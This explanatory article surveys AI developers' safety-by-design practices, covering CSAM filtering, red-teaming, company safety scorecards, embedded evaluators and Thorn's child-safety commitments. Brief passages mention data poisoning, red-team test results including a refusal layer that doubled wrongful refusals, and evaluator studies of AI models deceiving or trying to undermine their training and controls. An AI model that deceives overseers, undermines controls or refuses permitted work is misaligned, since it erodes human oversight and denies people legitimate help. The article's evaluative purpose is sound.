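# Safety by design among AI developers and the question of a legal minimum

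## What safety by design means for an AI developer

Safety by design means building protection against foreseeable harm into a system from planning to withdrawal, instead of reacting after harm occurs. This work falls first on the developer, the company that trains an AI model, because it makes the earliest choices about what the model is for, which data it learns from and who can access it. The deployer, which may be the same company, builds a product on the model and offers it to users. Both can add safeguards, which are measures that make harmful outputs or uses less likely, such as filters, refusals and age limits.

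The common alternative to safety by design is moderation after the fact. A company launches its product, waits for complaints, then deletes the offending material and bans the account. The delay matters little for some harms but is most of the problem for others. When a fake nude of a pupil has gone round a school, deleting the original repairs very little. Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, distinguishes designing *ex ante*, before harm, from retrofitting *ex post*, after it. The question in Howell's title is fair, since no company foresees everything. Australia's online safety regulator allows for this by including "constant monitoring for unanticipated harms" after release in its account of safety by design for AI (eSafety, 2024). A company that practises safety by design therefore still moderates, but it addresses the harms it can foresee before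 release.

### Origins in privacy, online safety and security

Privacy regulators took this approach first. Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, set out "privacy by design" in the mid-1990s with seven principles, according to Fordham University's *Privacy by Design*. Engineers were to consider data protection from the start of the design phase and, for example, collect only the personal data they needed.

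eSafety began applying the same reasoning to abuse on online services in 2018. The principles in eSafety's *Safety by Design* (2019) are service provider responsibility, user empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. Those are broad headings, and the useful content sits in the steps beneath them. A company should name people who answer for user safety, write a risk assessment, set privacy and safety controls to their most secure level by default, and publish yearly figures on reported abuse. In a talk on the regulator's website, under eSafety's *Safety by Design*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant compares such protections to seatbelts, which drivers now take for granted more than fifty years after the campaign for them began.

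Cyber security agencies reached a similar position through their work on hacking. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published guidance in April 2023 and reissued it that October with 13 other governments, as reported in Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023). In the revised version, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the agencies argue that security cannot be "bolted on" later. They also want products to be "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks out of the box at no extra charge. The agencies extend these principles to makers of AI models. They acknowledge that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities, that development may cost more, and that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow much of the advice. The difficulty for smaller manufacturers matters for any legal minimum,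 a level of safety practice that the law requires of every company in scope.

AI also brings risks that ordinary software lacks, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. Because of these risks, the UK government issued a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). But security is only part of safety. An image generator that keeps out every intruder can still make a sexual picture of a real woman for a paying customer. In 2024, Thorn, a US child-protection charity, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human addressed this kind of misuse by working with AI companies to extend safety by design across the whole life of a generative model. In an interview for Marketplace's *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn credited eSafety with the framework and said the new work added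 specific detail.

### One image generator from first plan to withdrawal

Official guides divide the life of an AI system in different ways. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) divides it into developing, deploying and maintaining, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) separates planning, data, building and validation. The exact divisions matter less than the warning in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* that gaps in any phase can undermine the entire system. Easel, an invented example, is an app that turns typed descriptions and uploaded photographs into pictures. One company trains the model and runs the app.

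Easel's team starts by writing down what the product is for and how people will predictably misuse it: sexual pictures of real people, forged news photographs, and images of child abuse. At this stage, the team can prevent some misuse by leaving a feature out, so Easel will draw people from text but will not edit clothing in uploaded photographs. The list may be too short, for example because the team thought about celebrities but not about teenagers making pictures of their classmates. The team can extend it later, but by then customers may be paying for a feature that has to be removed. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* similarly urges companies that build on its models to consider misuse at the earliest possible stage, before they have to retrofit safeguards into a complicated product.

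The next step is gathering training images, in very large numbers and often from the open web. Some may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that covers real photographs, altered photographs and AI-generated images. Developers have two main tools for finding it. Hash matching turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, which are listed by bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). A perceptual hash still matches after someone has resized or compressed the image, but hash matching cannot find images that nobody has catalogued. A classifier, a model that estimates whether an image belongs to a category, can catch new material, but it also misses some abuse images and flags some harmless ones.

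Easel's developer uses both tools. Its classifier might still miss victims with dark skin more often than victims with light skin, a bias that Thorn warns about. Thorn also advises developers of open models to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material, because some models can combine what they learned separately. Cleaning a dataset costs money, can traumatise the people who do it, and, if overdone, makes the model worse at harmless tasks. Yet no later filter fully replaces it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes removal as a way to keep a model from developing the capability in the first place. Once a model has been trained on the bad pictures, the developer has to retrain or edit it to undo their effect, and Thorn accepts that either may be impractical.

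During training the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Easel's developer uses this stage to build in provenance marking, which records that a picture came from an AI system. The record can be stored in the file's metadata, as under the industry standard C2PA, or in a watermark, a pattern in the picture too faint to see. Metadata can include details such as the prompt, while a watermark usually shows only whether a particular tool made the image. People can try to remove either, so Thorn favours using both, and for open models it suggests training the watermark into the part of the network that draws the picture. Easel's watermark might also be lost when a phone app shrinks the file. The developer can improve the marking in later versions, but pictures already in circulation will stay poorly marked.

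Testing relies heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can find its faults before release. The results can be hard to act on. OpenAI (2025) ran thousands of adversarial conversations from red-teamers against the image generator in its GPT-4o model. With only prompt and output filters, the system stayed within policy 95.5% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, that rose to 97.1%, but the share of acceptable requests that the system allowed fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The extra layer prevented about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the violations are, which the percentages do not measure.

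The law also restricts what testers may try. Creating CSAM is a crime in every context in the UK, so most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. In November 2025 ministers introduced measures that would let them authorise a small number of testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Language can limit testing too. Easel's red-teamers work in English, but the app launches in Spanish as well. Thorn advises companies not to offer a service in a language where they cannot protect its users. Easel can test in Spanish after launch, but users may find the faults first.

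The release method is the hardest decision to reverse, because a developer can pause a hosted launch but cannot recall published weights. The developer can keep Easel on its own servers, where every request passes through its filters, or it can publish the weights (the trained parameters). Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, which helps researchers and small companies but means the developer can no longer control how it is used. AISI expects offenders to go on misusing open-weight models on their own machines, and concludes that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse. If a developer cannot fix a dangerous model, Thorn recommends hosted use only. Easel's developer keeps the weights private and opens the app to a few thousand invited users first. This limited launch fails as a safeguard if the invited users are well-behaved hobbyists who don't resemble the eventual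 public.

Many users never open a settings menu, so the default settings determine which protections they get. On Easel, the strictest filters are on for every account until a product manager who wants more activity adds a relaxed mode and makes it the default. Anyone with authority can restore the strict default in an afternoon, but they can't undo the pictures that the relaxed mode has already let through.

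OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes such filters in a real product. They check the request before generation begins, everything that enters the image tool, and the finished picture. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.) The company ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Its main model showed the user a forbidden image for 1.09% of them, against 1.64% for the previous version, a difference too small to be statistically significant. For sexual prompts the figure was 0.52%. The system blocked 89.1% of those prompts and drew something harmless for only 10.4%, which gives an idea of how much it depends on the filters. The blocking happens in the service around the model, so a downloaded copy would not automatically include it.

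Monitoring begins with the first real users. OpenAI says it produces more than 3 billion images a week, a figure that The Next Web notes nobody has independently audited. Multiplying that figure by the 1.09% would be a mistake, since ordinary users do not send OpenAI's hostile test prompts. The weekly total is close to 5,000 images a second, so software has to do nearly all the monitoring. Easel has a button for reporting pictures, and reports go to trained staff. This system can fail if reports triple after a launch but staffing stays the same, leaving urgent cases waiting behind complaints about badly drawn hands. Easel also needs to link pictures to accounts so that it can later determine who made them.

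How long a correction takes depends on where the fault lies. Thorn distinguishes action against a user, such as a strike or a ban, from action on the system, such as a new filter rule that blocks a type of prompt. Easel's developer can add a rule the same day, but retraining may take months. A rule may also be too broad and block medical illustrations, so Thorn wants people involved in enforcement decisions and a way for users to appeal. The rule may also stop working on the next version of the model, which is easy to miss if nobody checks.

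When the developer eventually withdraws the model, it shuts down access, tells the deployers that depend on it, and keeps whatever records the law requires. If a deployer has a contract for the old version and asks for six more months, the faulty model may stay in use after the developer has judged it unfit. Withdrawal is even less effective for an open-weight model. Websites can delete their copies and recognise identical files by their cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that matches only exact copies, but copies on private computers remain.

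### Developer, deployer and hosting site

Easel is a simpler case than much of the market because one company does everything. More often, a developer trains the model, a deployer builds an app around it, and, for open-weight models, a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai distributes the files. Each controls something the others cannot. Only the developer can clean the training data. The deployer knows its users, including how many of them are children, and chooses the app's default settings. The hosting site decides which models to offer for download and which to remove.

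Thorn proposes that hosting sites sort image models by how likely they are to produce CSAM. A site should refuse any model optimised to produce it. A model that can produce such material, whether on request or by accident, should stay off the site until its developer has added safeguards. Sites should also assess the models they already host and apply the same rules. If a site cannot assess models itself, Thorn recommends that it require a child-safety section in the model card, the short document that describes a model. This takes less work but is a weaker check, because the developer fills in the card. AISI and Thorn addressed both developers and hosting sites in a further protocol, which Thorn (2025) announced that December.

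Responsibility can also shift from one company to another. OpenAI tells the companies building on its models that they are responsible for their users' compliance with the law, and it bans apps whose makers do not fix persistent problems. This is reasonable up to a point, since the deployer sees things OpenAI does not. But a small deployer may assume that the developer's filters are enough while the developer assumes that the deployer has added its own, which can leave users without adequate protection.

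### Four meanings of "adoption"

A claim that an AI company has adopted safety by design may rest on no more than a promise. For instance, eleven companies had signed up to the child-safety principles that Thorn (2024) published. Such a signature is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law requires, and it shows what the company was willing to say at the time.

A company may also report that it carries out a practice. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) collects such reports, and OpenAI's system card is a more detailed example. These reports are useful, particularly when they contain figures and disclose errors, as the system card does with its automated labels. But the company chooses what to measure and when to publish, and Inman Grant calls the usual result "selective transparency".

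Outsiders may have checked a company's practice. The strong form of this check is an independent audit, done by a body the company does not control. eSafety's *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* included third-party audits in its list of measures. But Thorn's 2024 guide placed them under "further opportunities", a category for steps that were still immature or beyond the means of smaller organisations. A company could therefore follow all of Thorn's main recommendations without letting outsiders inspect its practice.

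Finally, someone may have shown that the practice reduces harm. This is much harder, and an audit is not enough, because an auditor can confirm that a filter runs without learning whether fewer people get hurt. OpenAI's 1.09% comes from testing a filter against a fixed set of prompts. To measure harm, researchers would need evidence from outside the company, such as victims' reports before and after a change, and they would have to check whether offenders had moved to another model. Raw totals do not help much. The IWF's count of reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, after the companies had made their promises to Thorn. That rise does not prove that the promises failed, because the images may have come from models whose makers promised nothing, and the number might have been higher without the promises.

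## How independent graders score AI companies

Outsiders judging which AI developers practise safety by design have to rely mostly on what those developers publish. Two projects have turned such documents into comparable scores. University researchers scored 16 companies on the promises they made to the White House in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers twice a year. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises and see material that neither set of graders had.

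### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report faults, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

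Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to assess from public documents how far the companies had kept their word. They used excerpts from the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. For red-teaming, the three indicators were whether the company tests its own models, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the testing covers every risk the commitment lists, from biological weapons to bias. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on about a quarter of the decisions is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to vague wording in the commitments. For instance, it is hard to say what counts as enough to "protect children".

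The researchers accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, research papers and product policies. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. This rule made some scores harsh and others generous. Adobe disclosed that it red-teams its image generator, Firefly, but got no point because it did not make clear which risks the testing covers. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

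The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, and every other company had signed at least 15 months before. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, and the September group averaged 44.6%.

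Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most capable models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Part of that gap exists because companies earned points for sharing information simply by belonging to the Forum. The members are also among the richest companies on the list and can presumably afford to hire more people to write safety documents.

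The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. But half of them made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave those companies full marks by default. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Protecting model weights scored lowest. The paper gives the average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results because it reports Palantir's score inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points for this commitment, but the table of scores gives it all three. Companies have a reasonable excuse for saying little, since a detailed account of their security could help a thief, but for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Some of the signatories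 also develop few models of their own, so the commitment never suited them well.

The next-lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report faults. Half the companies scored zero, which is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. On individual indicators, every company reported what its models can do, which also promotes the models, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

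A high score means a company had published evidence of doing what it promised. It does not show whether the promise changed what the company did, since some companies would have red-teamed their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success and require companies to report their progress, partly so that the public can tell whether a promise made a difference.

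### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

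Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they assessed. The reviewers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. They graded each domain as a whole, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give its indicators. The Institute converted the letters to numbers on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

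The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons. Current harms covers safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), privacy, military use and the company's record of incidents. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and governance includes whistleblower protection.

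| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
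| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some companies outscore higher-ranked ones in individual categories. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, beat Meta on current harms but failed on risk assessment. Outsiders can run safety benchmarks on a company's model without its help, but only the company can publish its own tests for dangerous capabilities. On biological risk, the reviewers' evidence sheets for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral contain only the words "Not Mentioned". Meta published far more about its testing but received a low mark for current harms, along with criticism of its record on children's safety, which one reviewer linked to a $375 million jury finding. xAI earned a D for having a safety framework and an F for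 current harms, where reviewers cited sexualised images of real people, including minors, produced by its Grok chatbot.

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six failing grades and none above a D+. The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing, the domain that depends most directly on what a company chooses to publish.

### How OpenAI got its grade

Risk assessment has six indicators, and the one on dangerous-capability tests has the longest evidence sheet. For OpenAI, the sheet describes tests of GPT-5.5. The biology tests included 350 unpublished virology questions and a troubleshooting test on 52 laboratory protocols, with 12 PhD scientists as the baseline. To test hacking, OpenAI had the model attack 15 simulated networks. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had "High" capability in both areas but fell short of its top level, "Critical".

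OpenAI's results on the other indicators were mixed. It ran some tests on a version of the model that refused fewer requests, which better shows what a determined user could get out of it. It also brought in outside testers, including government institutes in the US and UK, and paid rewards for finding ways around its biological safeguards. But no company, including OpenAI, had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI also offered to pay its outside testers, which the panel saw as a limit on their independence, and the outside tests finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The reviewers used their own judgment in weighing this evidence, and their grades averaged a C+ (2.3).

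With the other five letters converted in the same way, the six scores are 2.3 for risk assessment, 2.0 for current harms, 2.3 for safety frameworks, 1.3 for existential safety, 2.0 for governance and 2.7 for information sharing. Their average is 2.10, but the published score is 2.28. The gap is probably due to rounding, because the overall grades in the table fit a rule that a company keeps a letter until its score reaches the next one up. A C+ could then stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and OpenAI's six letters would fit any overall score from 2.10 to about 2.45.

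The same rule helps resolve an inconsistency in the index, which lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text. The C looks right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the table also marks the grade as a drop from the previous edition's C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an average 0.3 higher in one domain, roughly the step from a D to a D+, would have kept it from failing overall. Differences of a few hundredths of a point therefore mean little, but the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to close this way.

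### Silence, paperwork and the reviewers' views

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The survey makes transparency and practice harder to separate, because the four companies that didn't answer it, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less inclined to fill in surveys, but not answering also lowers a company's score directly, because answering is one of the 37 indicators and the answers supply evidence for others. This was the first year xAI didn't answer, and its grade fell from a D to an F, so some of that fall may reflect missing information.

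Good paperwork can also make a company look safer than it is. The index handles this better than a yes-or-no rubric because its reviewers can mark down a policy they don't believe in. They gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks but counted the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against it. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers and called xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also criticised Anthropic and others for weakening their pledges to pause development, though Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework.

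That freedom makes the grades harder to check. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a company got a C because every grader thought it mediocre or because half thought it good and half thought it bad. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a score and a reason for each of their 480 decisions, so a reader can look up why Adobe, for example, got no point for red-teaming.

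The Institute also has policy aims of its own, which show in the index. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, another tracks its position on AI safety laws, and the index ends with a call for "a floor of practice" across the industry. A company that thinks the extreme risks are exaggerated will lose marks for that opinion. One test of how much this matters is to average the published letter grades for every domain except existential safety. The order of the companies stays the same, except that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, which had led it by only 0.01. Leaving out information sharing as well does not change the order further. The ranking therefore does not depend on the domain where the Institute's views are most obvious, although those views could still have influenced which indicators it chose and how strict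 the panel was.

The four companies in both gradings rank in nearly the same order, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, then Google, then Meta. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of graders read much the same kind of document. The index also leaves out most of what companies do to secure their model weights, on the grounds that they seldom disclose it. Companies scored lowest on this security in the White House study, and public documents are a poor basis for judging it in either grading.

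### Why the European company came last

Mistral, the top European AI company according to the index, finished last even though the EU regulates AI more heavily than the US does. Opponents of a legal minimum could take this as a sign that regulation does little for safety.

Comparing Mistral's grade with those of American developers is too loose a test to show whether EU law makes companies safer. EU rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, so the American developers at the top of the table have to deal with them too. Mistral is also only one company, is new to the index, and did not answer the survey. The Institute gathered its evidence as compliance deadlines in the EU and US were approaching, and it says enforcement of the EU's safety obligations could still make a difference. A fair test of the law would compare grades before and after that enforcement.

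Missing documents do not fully explain Mistral's grade, however. The company did badly on the safety benchmarks in the current-harms domain, which do not depend on what a company publishes about itself. It had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to develop safety frameworks, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two years later the index recorded no published framework from Mistral. If its grade is evidence against regulation, it is also evidence against voluntary commitments.

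The index uses the same sentence to attribute the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation. But all three work under the same national laws, and DeepSeek failed while the other two received a D-, so those laws alone do not explain the difference in their grades.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Graders who rely on public documents can't see how a company behaves before a release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that even hands-on testing comes too late if outsiders get only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff are using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The index's finding that OpenAI's outside tests came late is an example of this problem.

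METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had tried out closer access early in 2026. In the pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw "chains of thought" in which those models work through problems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared this arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks.

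Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work on these terms. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The month before, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

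In one of its first results, METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version the company had given it. A public scorecard could not have included this check, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had to take official reports as truthful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public one, Anthropic described a marked speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic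 risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's larger study, over 11 weeks between August and October, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report and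 accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers still have to trust METR, though this is better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR may disclose whether redactions affected its findings.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the people, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which requests the company declined. It can't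 publish results on internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people for four months, to study whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the scheme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the scheme does not meet the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors, given that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone.

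Gyges (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's criticism of the August risk report suggests that these ties have not kept it quiet. They matter more for whether the public will believe METR when it finds nothing wrong.

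These assessments also cover narrow subjects. METR's first report from Anthropic deals with the speed of AI research, while Transluce and Apollo Research are studying deception and similar behaviour in OpenAI's models. A parent will learn little from any of them about whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager.

Access also depends on the company's consent. The four developers that took part in METR's early pilot were the same four that ranked highest in the Summer 2026 index. Evaluators would learn most by working inside companies like DeepSeek and Mistral, with access to their systems, because these companies have published so little that graders can hardly tell whether they neglect safety or just don't report what they do.

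## The 2024 child-safety commitments and what the companies reported

In April 2024 ten AI companies promised to build protection against child sexual abuse into their models and to publish their progress. These promises are a favourable test of voluntary practice, because no company defends such abuse and they were more detailed than the promises made to the White House the year before. The results were still uneven, as some companies supplied figures and let Thorn list what they had left undone, while others sent links to documents they had already published.

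### How Thorn obtained the promises

Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced the commitments on 23 April 2024. Thorn opened its announcement by naming nine companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) also lists Amazon. Invoke, which sells software for generating images, joined in July and brought the total to eleven. The companies range from Civitai, a hosting site, to Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios.

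The two organisations had worked on the initiative for about a year, with some help from inside the companies. Thorn later held a conference panel at which trust and safety leaders from Google and Invoke described how they had persuaded their employers to agree.

Thorn could not compel anyone, so a company could sign up to the principles alone or accept Thorn's detailed recommendations as well. Thorn and All Tech Is Human asked for quarterly reports, but some companies would agree only to annual ones, according to Portnoff in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. The three that reported quarterly were Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, all far smaller than Google or Meta. Meta (2024) described the principles as "to be applied as appropriate", which lets Meta decide when they apply. 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* described the signatories as "actively enabling"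 the images they now promised to fight.

xAI, the developer of Grok, never joined the list. Nor did Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Hugging Face is missing too, and so is Black Forest Labs, whose image generator Mistral uses. These companies may do some of the same work, but they owe Thorn no account of it.

### Nine promises under three headings

The principles correspond to stages in a model's life, and each contains three narrower promises. Under "develop", the companies promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, to stress-test whether models can produce it, and to mark AI-generated media in ways that still work when people try to hide its origin. Under "deploy", they promised to detect and block abuse in their products, to assess models before hosting them, and to encourage other developers to take responsibility, for example by putting a child-safety section in each model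 card.

The "maintain" heading covers what happens after release. The companies promised to remove abusive models from their platforms and search results, along with "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. They also promised to invest in research and to fight CSAM on their own platforms. Most of these promises extend to child sexual exploitation material, which Thorn defines to include grooming messages, sexual extortion and sexualised pictures of children without nudity.

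The wording is firm on training data, where the companies are "committed to detecting and removing" CSAM and to reporting what they confirm. It is weaker on watermarks, where they promised only solutions "such as considering incorporating" them, as far as technically feasible, and on model cards, where they "will endeavor" to provide information. A company can keep a promise to consider watermarks without changing its product. None of the nine promises has a deadline or a numerical target.

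### Who answered and who accepted a list of gaps

In October 2025, Thorn published its first annual report on all eleven companies, covering April 2024 to April 2025. A company could send links to existing documents, answer a survey, or both. If it answered the survey, it could also let Thorn compare its answers with its commitments and list the gaps under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

| Company | How it reported | Thorn's analysis of gaps |
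|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Links only | No analysis |
| Microsoft | Links only | No analysis |
| Stability AI | Links only | No analysis |
| Anthropic | Links and survey | No analysis |
| Google | Links and survey | No analysis |
| Meta | Survey | No analysis |
| OpenAI | Survey | No analysis |
| Mistral AI | Survey | Partial, 9 gaps |
| Civitai | Survey | Complete, 8 gaps |
| Invoke | Survey | Complete, 6 gaps |
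| Metaphysic | Survey | Complete, 3 gaps |

The last four companies look worst in this table because they were the most open. Companies that stay silent lose marks in the Future of Life Institute's index, but here they avoid a published list of their failings. The seven that accepted no analysis include the richest signatories, which can best afford to close any gaps. A link can still be useful. Stability AI's, for example, leads to a transparency report for the same twelve months, covering its video, image, 3D and audio models. But the company chose its own headings, so readers cannot easily compare the report with the survey answers.

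Thorn states in its annual report that it did not confirm or investigate what the companies told it, and it does not guarantee that the data are accurate. Thorn also supplies detection tools to some of the signatories, including OpenAI, so it is not a detached observer.

### Cleaning the training data

Google gave the fullest account among the large developers. It filters data at several stages with hash matching and child-safety classifiers. In 2025 it found CSAM in datasets it was preparing for training and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The disclosure counts in Google's favour, because finding nothing could have meant that the filters weren't working.

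Meta also filters its data, but it exempts datasets that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms that it believes already screen for CSAM. One of its criteria is whether the platform says publicly that it uses standard tools, so Meta relies partly on the platform's own account. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching, although it released no models that produce images, video or audio in this period. OpenAI said in a single sentence that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces the personal data in its datasets.

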